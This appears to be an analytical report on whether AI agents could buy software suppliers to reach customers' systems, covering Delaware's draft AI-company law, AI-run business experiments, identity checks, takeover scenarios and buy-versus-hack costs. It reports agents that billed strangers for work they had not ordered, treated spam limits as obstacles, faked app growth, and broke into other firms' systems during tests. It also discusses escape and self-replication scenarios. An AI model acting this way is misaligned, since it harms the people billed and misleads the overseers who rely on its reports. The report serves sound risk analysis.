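The draft has no clause on subsidiaries, acquiring other companies or access to other people's computer systems. An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, and could do whatever is "necessary or convenient" to pursue it. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that "anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company". An AIC with a suitable statement of purpose could therefore probably buy an MSP.

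The draft places some limits on AICs. An AIC can test its product only with "counterparties", which the draft defines as organisations, so it probably could not buy a business directly from an individual founder. The committee can attach conditions to its approval, and officials can suspend an AIC that goes beyond its approved application. Applicants must also describe the risks to outsiders and how they will secure other people's data. A committee member who read "acquire IT companies" in an application could ask about those companies' passwords, but the draft does not require anyone to ask.

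The disclosure rule would not cover the people most at risk, the customers of a company that an AIC buys. If an AIC bought the hospital's MSP, it would have to tell the seller that it was an AIC. Nobody would have to tell the hospital, because it would be a customer of the MSP, not of the AIC, and the MSP would keep its ordinary name. Requiring an AIC to notify the customers of any company it buys would close this gap.

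### Supporters and critics

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that companies will use autonomous AI even if US law doesn't provide for it, but that the activity will then move offshore and onto anonymous systems. An AIC would leave a record of its AI agent's actions and give anyone harmed by them a party to sue. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents are already making transactions with no clear party to hold accountable.

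These benefits would come mainly from businesses that choose to apply. Someone who wanted to hide an AI agent's role would have little reason to pick a company that must disclose it when they could use an ordinary LLC. The trial could still show courts and legislators what goes wrong when an honest owner leaves an AI agent in charge.

Critics have focused on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said that it seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a warning from two researchers that such companies could clone themselves to escape accountability. The draft addresses part of this problem by requiring applicants to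 swear that they can shut down their AI agent. But dissolving a company does not delete copies of its software elsewhere, and an owner who can stop one copy may not know about the others.

Norm Ai's role has also drawn attention. The company makes AI software for legal and compliance work, and Nay is its founder and chief executive. His article with Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, describes a public-private partnership, led by Norm Ai, to develop the framework for businesses that want to take part. The Secretary would chair the committee that admits them, choose two of its other members and set the minimum capital. The draft gives Norm Ai no formal role, and a firm with relevant expertise may have useful advice, but the Secretary would be regulating an industry alongside one of its members.

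On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting states' AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The committee's press release complained of a "lack of transparency". That complaint has some basis, because the draft exempts the records applicants submit to the state from Delaware's public-records law.

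Delaware also has a financial motive. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told its AI commission in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". LoPucki feared that competition for such fees would lead to lenient laws. It has not yet done so in Delaware, where the draft is stricter about ownership than the existing LLC law.

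No AIC exists yet. As of 19 November 2026, the bill was still a draft and had not yet been introduced, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### States that deny AI personhood

Some states have instead passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI.

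These laws prevent an AI agent from owning a company in its own name, which it could not do anyway, but they do not clearly prevent it from running one. A Utah LLC is a legal person whether its owner makes the decisions, hires a manager or follows a computer's recommendations. Even an AIC would be legally separate from the AI agent that managed it. The Delaware draft does, however, count the agent as a "person" in its role as manager, and another state might reject that treatment.

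Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, addresses control more directly. It would prohibit AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. This would rule out an AIC, but it would be hard to enforce against a human director who approves whatever an AI agent proposes.

### Borrowing someone else's status

An AI agent doesn't need legal status of its own if it can act through a person or company that has it. A human can form an ordinary LLC, open its bank account and let an agent decide what it buys and signs. The LLC is the legal buyer, and its contracts are as valid as any other company's. According to GovTech, Secretary Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI commission that AI agents could be used to buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because the process has various "human touches".

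An AI agent can run a business that someone else owns. An agent called Luna already manages a shop in San Francisco, and Skyfall AI plans to own the businesses that its AI runs. The owners can overrule the software and can be taken to court.

That protection depends on how carefully the owner checks what the agent is doing. An owner who signs whatever the agent sends may not notice that it is buying a managed service provider to get the passwords the provider holds. The Americans who helped North Korean IT workers broke the law by deceiving employers, but an LLC owner commits no crime merely by taking an AI agent's advice on which company to buy.

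## How much of this can AI agents do today?

AI agents can already run small online businesses and recruit staff if people supply the company, the bank account and the signatures. Most of the businesses they have run in public experiments have lost money. No agent appears to have bought a company on its own, although the startup Skyfall AI has bought three companies and put agents in charge of them. Much of this evidence comes from startups that build such agents and report their own results.

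### Earning money

In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol took over GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs told the agent to grow the business as much as possible and gave it 24 hours, $350, an email address and unrestricted use of a computer. The agent made some useful changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors hampered its attempts to advertise through Apple and Meta. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and ended by making the app free.

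Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the second experiment, in which seven leading models were told to make as much money as they could with $300 each and up to 72 hours. The agents had a computer, a bank account and a way to take payments, but no existing business.

| | One existing app | Seven new businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Money at the start | $350 | $2,100 |
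| Money at the end | $250.50 | $1,740.20 |
| Cost of running the models | About $350 | About $2,800 |
| New users | 5 | 0 |
| Revenue | $0 | $0 |

The $350 for the first experiment's model is an estimate, the total loss of $447 minus the agent's spending. The second experiment's revenue excludes $5 that one agent paid itself. Together, the seven agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Most of the agents also chose to pause for much of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

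Running the models cost far more than anything the agents bought. In the second experiment, it cost an average of about $400 per agent for three days, so each agent needed to earn more than $130 a day to pay for its own computing.

Three days is a short trial, though, and few human founders would have earned anything in that time either. Seven is also a small number of attempts. If each agent had a one-in-three chance of earning something, all seven would still fail about 6% of the time. Someone who wanted an agent to succeed could also run many of them. If each has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is

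1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent had a 5% chance of success, 100 agents would almost certainly produce at least one success. But at Bottleneck Labs' costs, they would use up about $45,000, three times the price of the Display Widgets plugin. Anyone with that much to spend could buy the plugin directly instead of having agents earn the money first.

Andon Labs, a startup that studies AI-run businesses, has run longer trials. Its agent Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that by September, about five months after the project became public,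 Luna had $60,000 left and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has not done much better under an agent called Mona. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Anyone in the kitchen would have caught some of Mona's early mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones.

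Anthropic has tested its own models as shopkeepers since 2025, beginning with a vending operation in its office. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports Anthropic's finding that the agents still needed substantial human support after they were given better tools. Wall Street Journal reporters talked one AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Agents have improved somewhat since then. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says the earlier vending agents kept buying when they were nearly bankrupt, while Luna is more aware of how much money it has.

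These results make it unlikely that a typical agent starting with no money could soon earn enough to buy a supplier. They matter less if somebody gives the agent the money. Luna's remaining $60,000, for example, was four times the price of Display Widgets.

### Running a company

It is easier to run a business that already has customers than to start a new one, and AI agents are better suited to handling online software than fresh food. Skyfall AI's experiment therefore resembles an agent running a supplier more closely than running a shop or café does.

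In July 2026, Skyfall AI announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software business and try to double its revenue within six months with minimal human oversight. By 9 November it had bought three businesses, and a network of AI agents called Steve-001 was running them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business's monthly revenue had grown by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. The third was too new to judge.

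The first business passed the target well ahead of schedule, but it is hard to judge how impressive that is. Skyfall AI's November announcement gives growth rates but no dollar amounts. A business that went from $500 a month to $1,139 would have grown by the same percentage. A new human owner might also have raised revenue by attending to a neglected product, and Skyfall AI has no comparison business to rule this out. It measured the growth over a quarter but says only that Steve had run the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before the agents took over.

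The second business looks better in the announcement, which says that its revenue stabilised after falling steadily for five years. Both descriptions can be true, because stopping a long decline is an achievement even if revenue has not recovered.

Skyfall AI's earlier research was less encouraging about AI managers. In Mini Amusement Parks, a theme park management simulator it published in late 2025, human players did several times better than agents built on the leading language models. Gil (2026) reports in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that models did well on simple tasks in Skyfall AI's tests but struggled when decisions had long-term consequences. The models in the original study are now about a year old, and newer ones might do better. Skyfall AI also has a commercial reason to stress the weaknesses of ordinary language models, since it sells an alternative.

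The company calls that alternative a "world model", a program that represents how a business's customers, revenue and costs affect one another. Steve uses it to estimate the result of an action, such as a cheap advertising campaign, before spending the money. Afterwards, Steve compares the forecast with what happened and revises the program. Steve can also change its own code and instructions. During a website update, two agents kept passing the job back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to finish it. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

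An article by UNLEASH (2026), a publication for personnel managers, gives the experiment a decent chance of working, but argues that success would only show that running a small software company was mostly administration all along. This is a fair argument against the idea of an AI chief executive. It is less reassuring about hostile purchases, because the owner of a supplier only needs to handle administration to keep its customers.

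Someone who buys a supplier for its access has a much easier task than Skyfall AI has set itself. The business only has to run well enough that customers don't leave or start asking questions, even if it doesn't grow or make a profit. The business that is 3% below its purchase level meets that standard.

Skyfall AI uses a "policy engine" to limit what Steve can do. This program checks each proposed action against rules. Depending on the type of decision, the amount of money and the effect on customers, it allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve refund up to $30 automatically and require approval for anything larger.

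Such rules work well for spending because an amount of money is easy to check, but access to data is harder to check. Copying a list of customers' passwords costs nothing and has no effect that customers can see, so a rule based on price or visible effects would not apply to it. The owner would need a separate rule about which data the agents may read and where they may send it. Skyfall AI does not say in its announcement whether its three businesses have such a rule.

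It is also unclear what access these businesses have. Steve can run subscription software and add-ons for Shopify, a service that hosts online shops, and such add-ons can often read a shop's orders and customer details. Skyfall AI planned public dashboards that show each business's results and the agents' decisions but not the business's name, so a customer could not use them to find out whether AI agents now run one of its suppliers.

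### Closing a deal

People appear to have made Skyfall AI's purchases. Owners could offer their companies through a form on its website, and the July plan had humans sign the acquisition documents, set up the bank accounts, and file the tax and regulatory documents. The company has not said in its announcements who chose the three businesses or negotiated the prices, and it does not list either job among Steve's tasks.

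Skyfall AI now plans to spend $2 million on five more startups, an average of $400,000 each. Founders will again apply to take part. Another startup, Rocketable, also buys software businesses to run with AI agents, and a person looks for its deals too. Rocketable's founder uses the company's page on the website of Y Combinator, an investment firm, to ask to meet owners whose products make $250,000 to $600,000 a year in profit.

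Agents have made smaller deals. In Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings between 69 of the company's employees, who had agreed to let software bargain for them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. In Bottleneck Labs' second experiment, an agent offered a programmer a free review of some code and got a public recommendation in return.

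Buying a company takes longer and involves more people. The sale of Essential Plugin took six weeks from the buyer's first message, about 14 times as long as the longer of Bottleneck Labs' two experiments. During that time, an agent would have to remember its promises, answer the seller's questions consistently and notice any inconsistencies in the accounts. A careless agent might overpay, but that might matter less to a buyer who wanted the supplier's access than to an ordinary investor.

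The smallest deals require much less. The buyer of Display Widgets negotiated by email and paid through PayPal. An agent with a funded account could plausibly do the same today, since each step involves writing messages or using a website. This is an inference from agents' ability to do these things separately, and nobody seems to have published a test of the whole process.

Agents can also be wrong about what they have agreed to. Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, according to PYMNTS, but the law required a human notary, and Andon Labs had signed it. An owner who relies on an agent's summary of a purchase could misunderstand what the company has bought, so someone needs to read the documents.

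### Passing identity checks

Banks and payment companies normally have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a process called *know your customer* (KYC). The 2026 experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent could pass this check, because they left it to people. Bottleneck Labs gave its agents working bank and payment accounts, Luna has a card that belongs to Andon Labs, and Skyfall AI's plan had humans open the accounts.

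In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which used 20 groups of tasks to test directly whether AI models could copy themselves and survive without human help. In the part on obtaining money and computing power, the five models tested could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results don't show what current agents can do.

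The closest recent evidence concerns ordinary logins and payments. In the GutCheck experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble using money that already belonged to it. A fault at the bank's card service kept it from getting the security code for a new card. A second card failed because the agent's session had expired and it then logged in with the wrong email address. These problems reflect the equipment as much as the model, and Bottleneck Labs admits that it had not tested the card service well enough. The agent apparently did make a payment eventually, since its balance fell by $99.50, the exact price of an order it had placed.

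Anti-bot checks also hindered the agent. One stopped it from posting on a forum for patients with irritable bowel syndrome, even though the forum's founder had given permission. The founder then agreed to post the message himself, which the check could not prevent.

Some companies now offer agents that come with accounts. Naïve, another startup listed by Y Combinator, advertises AI "employees" that have their own bank accounts and credentials and file documents as themselves, with no human involved. The listing gives no test results to support this. A bank account still needs a customer that the law recognises, so a person or company presumably legally holds each one. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that gives agents email, a phone, banking and a web browser so that they can run other people's organisations. It was a research preview with a waiting list.

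With products like these, an agent's measured ability to pass identity checks matters less. An agent does not need to prove its identity to a bank if its owner, or a company that rents accounts to agents, has already passed the bank's checks. The remaining safeguards are what the account provider knows about its customer and any monitoring it does of the agent's use of the account.

### Hiring people

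Recruitment is the requirement agents have come closest to meeting. When Andon Labs' café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026). Luna hired the staff of Andon Market and commissioned a mural. PYMNTS reports that Luna also mistakenly tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website's country menu.

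Andon Labs, rather than an AI agent, legally employs everyone at the San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. An agent without a company to guarantee pay might still find freelancers, but these experiments do not show how many people would accept its offer.

Managing the staff has proved harder than finding them. One of Luna's employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

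This kind of forgetting would be a problem for an agent that tried to repeat the xz Utils attack, which took more than two years. A better record-keeping system might solve it, since the policy was still in Luna's memory when Andon Labs told it to search, but in this case somebody had to notice that the agent had forgotten.

The staff also make up for the agent's mistakes. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk called Luna a "decent manager" but told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store". An agent that bought a supplier might similarly depend on the supplier's employees, who know how to keep the service working. They would also be well placed to notice a strange instruction from the new owner, such as an order to copy a customer's database.

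Hiring people could still remove several of the other obstacles. A person can sign a contract, visit a notary or answer a bank's questions, much as paid helpers did for the North Korean IT workers. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agent could recruit such helpers, and such a test would be hard to run without deceiving someone.

### Would an agent do this without being asked?

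OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' systems during tests that became public in summer 2026. These were intrusions, not deals, but they suggest that an agent pursuing a difficult goal may go beyond what its operators meant to allow. Sceptics attribute such incidents mainly to the test conditions, in which an agent may operate under weaker safeguards and have a poor idea of which systems are real.

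Two of Bottleneck Labs' agents billed strangers for code reviews they had not ordered. One, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, began by offering to review programmers' code for a fee, and sent so many unwanted emails that its email providers limited or blocked it. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails each invoice to the person billed, and used Stripe to send 50 invoices for between $49 and $599 each, worth $12,350 in total. The other, which ran on xAI's Grok 4.5, did the same for $81 after reaching its own email limit. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

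In its written reasoning, the Qwen agent considered whether sending an unsolicited invoice might be too aggressive. It decided this was a legitimate sales method because the recipients had already received a free review. The agent treated the limit on its emails as a technical obstacle, although the limit existed to protect people from messages like these.

The GutCheck agent spent its $99.50 on 50 testers and set up the campaign to reward them for paying for the app. The purchases would have looked like growth, although the business was funding its own sales. Bottleneck Labs says the agent turned to deceptive methods as its deadline approached, after the usual ways of advertising had failed.

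An agent that reasons like this might see buying a supplier as a legitimate way to get data that the supplier's customers had refused to share. Buying a company is legal and common, so the agent would probably find it less objectionable than billing strangers for work they never ordered. But none of Bottleneck Labs' agents could have afforded an acquisition, and sending spam when told to make money doesn't show that an agent is interested in privileged access.

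The instructions also encouraged bad behaviour. Both told the agent to get as much as possible, immediately, and the companies that release these models would not recommend giving one that instruction and unsupervised access to a bank account. Luna had a similar goal, to make a profit, but it worked for months under people who reviewed its important decisions. The best-known complaint about Luna's management is that it was too patient with an employee.

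## Why would an AI agent buy access instead of hacking?

An AI agent seeking access to a company's systems has little reason to buy one of the company's suppliers if hacking costs less. Today hacking usually would cost less because leading models are good at it, and agents rarely have much money to buy companies with. Buying makes more sense for an agent whose principal is rich and patient, or whose ordinary work includes buying companies.

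### Where the idea comes from

Since at least 2014, writers on AI risk have imagined AI systems earning money and hiring people, but hardly any describe an AI buying a supplier to gain access to its customers' systems.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI far more intelligent than people that secretly prepares to take over the world. It might pay for computing power and data through "licit or illicit economic activity", and persuade people to do physical work for it. Bostrom doesn't explain who would sign its contracts or hold its bank account. He argues that such an AI would find better plans than any human could, so a scenario written by a human can only show the minimum it might achieve. That argument doesn't apply to agents as limited as Luna, the shop manager that lost track of its own attendance policy.

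The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story that the magazine Nautilus published as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, a secretive team called the Omegas has an AI, Prometheus, do small jobs on Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each dollar spent on cloud computing brings in more than $2, and the money doubles every eight hours until income reaches about $1 million a day. The Omegas then start a media company that claims to buy its films from producers in remote places such as Yakutsk. The producers are fake, and Prometheus makes the films. Shell companies own the data centres, whose staff don't know what the computers are doing.

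In Tegmark's story, people do the parts that an AI would find hardest. The Omegas create thousands of accounts under false names, set up the shell companies months in advance, and keep Prometheus off the internet. Tegmark explains how a company could hide an AI's work from its own employees, but not how an AI could start the company.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, deals with ownership more directly. Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person. They recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, and show them how to make money. The allies rent servers and buy property for the AIs. Because all of it officially belongs to humans, the authorities may struggle to recognise the danger. Karnofsky calls this part speculative and doesn't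 explain what would stop an ally from keeping the money or going to the police. The AIs also want the property as a safe place to run, not as a way into other companies' systems.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) describe an AI, Sable, that steals a copy of itself from its developer. Sable earns salaries by posing as freelance programmers, arranges for a man in North Dakota to get rich by gambling and keep robots in his barn, and nudges some young people into starting a laboratory and emailing an investor. When Sable needs to escape, and again when it needs computer chips, Yudkowsky and Soares list several methods and write that one of them works and it doesn't matter which. They explain on the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that the story follows one arbitrary route among many with the same ending. This is a fair reply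 to an objection about a single detail, but it doesn't show how likely any one route is to succeed.

Sable first reaches other companies' networks through an ordinary sale. Hundreds of large companies already pay its developer for AI, and their employees connect the new model to their systems. An agent that customers install themselves doesn't need to buy a supplier, because it is already a supplier's product. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution deploys lawfully and that then exceeds its intended limits. It considers the second case more urgent to monitor and argues that it requires no new capabilities.

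*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative to a well-known forecast, imagines about 100,000 uncontrolled AIs by November 2026, 70% of them devoted to earning money. Later in the scenario, they get past cloud companies' identity checks by hacking, or by paying, persuading, deceiving or coercing people. Nothing on that scale is publicly known to have happened. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares four other stories, in which AIs rely on break-ins (one hacks a billion devices), scams, a cryptocurrency scheme and human helpers. None of these AIs buys a supplier, perhaps because a purchase would only slow down an AI that can already hack on that scale.

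One less familiar proposal comes closer to a corporate deal. *Advances in Agentic AI* (2025) outlines an idea for a NATO paper in which a hostile country uses AI to manipulate the market for a listed company's shares. The country reinvests the profits until it holds enough shares to get a board seat. The outline doesn't explain how one director would persuade the others or obtain an administrator's password.

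*The Capitalist Agent*, a short forum post, describes AI-run businesses that find customers, sign contracts and obtain certification for ISO 27001, a security standard that many customers expect their suppliers to meet. Customers who realise they are dealing with an AI keep quiet because both sides are making money. This is a plausible account of how an agent could be hired as a supplier, but a human still passes the bank's identity check and provides the starting capital.

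### The case for buying

The owner of a supplier can take months to learn how it works and can ask its staff to explain, whereas an intruder has to avoid notice from the start. For example, Essential Plugin's buyer controlled the plugins for almost 11 months before using the backdoor.

Access gained by buying a supplier also survives precautions that would end an ordinary intrusion. If a hospital changes the password that its managed service provider (MSP) uses, the hospital sends the MSP the new one. If a supplier signs its software, the buyer normally acquires the signing key, so customers' machines still accept updates after the sale.

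Safeguards against hacking may give AI agents another reason to prefer buying. The companies that develop leading models train them to refuse many hacking requests and run filters against cyber misuse. Britain's AI Security Institute had switched off these filters for its July 2026 test. Negotiating for a small software business looks like normal office work, so a filter for hacking would probably let it through. The safeguards might stop the agent only when it tried to misuse what it had bought. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it matters less for a model whose owner has removed the safeguards.

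### The case against

Buying access takes time. The buyer of Display Widgets began negotiating more than eight weeks before releasing a first update. An agent with a three-day task could not finish such a deal. During a longer task, the seller could back out or the agent's principal could notice what the agent was doing.

Buying access also creates records that an intruder can avoid. Wordfence traced the Display Widgets buyer partly through the email address on the PayPal payment, whose web domain led to the buyer's other businesses. The same person had used a false name to buy another plugin but signed one email with a real first name. An agent might avoid that slip, but it would still need a payment account and a name on the contract. Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement records and regulatory filings as easy for outsiders to monitor and moderately useful for detecting AI systems that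 have drifted out of control. They had no confirmed case to test these ratings against.

Other people can also undo a purchase. A bank can freeze the payment, and a platform can withdraw the product. WordPress.org closed all of Essential Plugin's plugins in one day, so the buyer's six-figure business could no longer reach new users.

A buyer is also limited to suppliers that are for sale. Essential Plugin was sold when its revenue was falling, and Display Widgets when it no longer mattered much to its owners. The managed service provider that runs a particular hospital's servers may not be for sale, but an intruder can still try to break into its systems.

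Leading models have shown in tests that they can carry out real intrusions. An OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*. No agent has shown a comparable ability to buy a company.

### What does access cost?

The known plugin purchases look very cheap per installation. Small MSPs rarely publish their sale prices, so the last row of this table is an illustration. It assumes an MSP with 80 customers, each paying $1,800 a month, that sells for one year's revenue.

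| Purchase | Price | Reach | Price per installation or customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display Widgets | $15,000 | About 200,000 installations | 7.5 cents |
| Essential Plugin, any six-figure price | $100,000 to $999,999 | About 400,000 installations | 25 cents to $2.50 |
| Essential Plugin, price implied by Flippa's listing | About $225,000 | 180,000 to 400,000 installations | 56 cents to $1.25 |
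| Illustrative MSP | $1,728,000 | 80 businesses | $21,600 |

On these assumptions, each customer gained by buying an MSP costs almost 300,000 times as much as a Display Widgets installation. That figure depends heavily on the MSP's sale price. At about 2.5 times annual revenue, the multiple at which Essential Plugin sold, the MSP would cost $54,000 per customer. A lower multiple seems more likely, because most of Essential Plugin's revenue was profit, whereas an MSP has to pay technicians.

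The gap is so large because a company's price depends on its income, and an MSP's customers pay every month. A provider that serves hospitals or banks would probably cost even more, since its contracts are larger and other companies would want to buy it.

A plugin can give its owner control of a website, which may be a neglected blog, while a managed service provider's password can open a company's email, files and backups. Dividing the price by the number of installations treats access to a blog and a hospital as equally valuable.

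The average price also understates what a buyer has to spend. Display Widgets cost 7.5 cents per installation, but the buyer had to pay $15,000 for all of them. This suits a spammer, who can use every website, but someone who wants one hospital's records would have to pay the MSP's full $1.7 million and would have no use for the other 79 customers.

To compare buying with hacking, suppose each attempt to break in costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. On average, one success then costs

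c / p

If each hacking attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, hacking is cheaper on average than a purchase at price *P* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*P*. There is no good public figure for *c*, but Bottleneck Labs spent about $400 to run each of its business agents for up to three days. If an attempted intrusion cost the same, hacking would be cheaper than buying Display Widgets if more than one attempt in 38 succeeded. The threshold would be about one in 560 for Essential Plugin and about one in 4,300 for the illustrative MSP. Even if each attempt cost ten times as much, hacking the MSP would be cheaper if more than about one attempt in 430 succeeded.

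This comparison is too favourable to hacking in some ways. It leaves out the risk that a failed attempt alerts the target, and it counts a few hours of stolen access as equal to years of ownership. It also ignores what the buyer gets back:

net cost of buying = price − profits while owning it − resale value

Essential Plugin made a profit of about $70,000 in 2024. At that rate, a buyer who paid $225,000 would recover the price in a little over three years and could then sell the business, although its falling revenue made this estimate optimistic. Someone who runs a supplier well could therefore get its access to customers' systems at no net cost. A buyer who attacks the customers and gets caught loses most of the future profits and resale value.

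### When each choice makes sense

Hacking suits an agent that has the skill and needs something once and soon, such as a single database. It also suits an agent with no money. Such an agent could steal enough to buy a supplier, as Sable might, but one that could steal $1.7 million could probably break into a small MSP directly. Stealing money to make a purchase would make sense only if the money were much less well protected than the supplier, or if the agent needed access for years.

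Buying access suits a principal that has ample funds and wants long-term access to many customers' systems. Governments are the most obvious candidates, and the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG shows how long a state may be willing to wait. Such a principal could already do this with human staff, so AI agents would mainly reduce the labour needed to find suitable suppliers and run them after the purchase.

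An agent with a lawful business goal may buy access without ever comparing it with hacking. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a startup whose agents negotiate licences, sign confidentiality agreements and complete investment deals as part of their assigned work. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that any agent with goals needs resources, and counts permissions and legal rights among them. A company's permission to enter its customers' systems is one such resource, and buying the company is an ordinary way to get that permission.

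Suppose a firm that sells appointment software to dentists tells its agent to find a profitable business to add. The agent recommends a backup service with 300 dental practices as customers, and the firm's owner approves the purchase because the price is reasonable. The service can read every practice's patient files, though the agent did not choose it for that reason and nobody has done anything wrong. A month later, the owner tells the agent to find more customers. The patient files contain thousands of names, addresses and treatment histories, and a spending limit would not stop the agent from using them. To prevent that, the owner would have needed to find out what access came with the service before buying it, and to restrict the agent's use of it from the first day.

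## Would merger or foreign-investment review stop the purchase?

The firm that bought a backup service with 300 dental practices as customers would probably not have needed any government's permission. Governments review company purchases mainly for harm to competition (*merger review*) and threats to national security (*foreign-investment review*). Merger review mostly covers deals far larger than the sale of a small supplier, and it is not designed to catch buyers who want customers' data. Foreign-investment review is better suited to that danger and can cover very small purchases, but officials may never hear of them. In the United States, it applies only when the buyer is foreign.

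### Merger review in the United States

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, the parties to a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before closing it. They must then wait, normally 30 days, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set* (2026). To look further, either agency can issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait.

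Deals worth $133.9 million or less need no antitrust filing, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). Above $535.5 million, the parties must file unless an exemption applies. Between those amounts, they must file only if one side has annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million, according to Mondaq's *US antitrust agency publishes revised HSR notification thresholds and filing fees*.

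The buyer's size includes everything under its *ultimate parent*, which the FTC defines as an entity that no other entity controls. The ultimate parent can be a human being, such as a woman who owns a holding company that owns the buyer. Holding half of a corporation's voting shares counts as control, and so does a contractual right to appoint half of its board. For a limited liability company (LLC), control means a right to half of the profits, or to half of the assets if the company closes.

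To block a deal, the antitrust agencies have to persuade a court that it may substantially lessen competition. Suppose an investor with no other technology businesses agrees to pay $600 million for a large managed service provider (MSP). The investor must notify the agencies and wait before closing, but the deal removes no competitor, so the agencies would have little reason to object, even if the investor wanted the MSP only for its hospital customers' patient records.

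The Act makes filings confidential, so officials who noticed something odd in one could not freely share it. According to the FTC, some companies must send a copy of their filing to the Department of War (formerly Defense). For other cases, the agencies have asked what would happen if they requested waivers from companies to share information with that department.

The agencies can also challenge a deal that was too small to report. In January 2013 the Justice Department sued Bazaarvoice, which sells software for customer reviews, over its purchase of its main rival, PowerReviews. The companies had not been required to report the deal, which had closed seven months earlier. The department won by arguing that customers had lost a choice of supplier, an argument it could not have made against a buyer from outside the industry.

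### The expanded filing form

Companies no longer have to use the longer HSR form that the FTC introduced in February 2025, which required fuller descriptions of how the merging companies compete with and supply each other. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026, and the old form returned on 19 March, although companies may still use the new one. The government's appeal is on hold until 31 December, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026). The agencies expected to propose another version by the end of the year but do not appear to have done so by early December.

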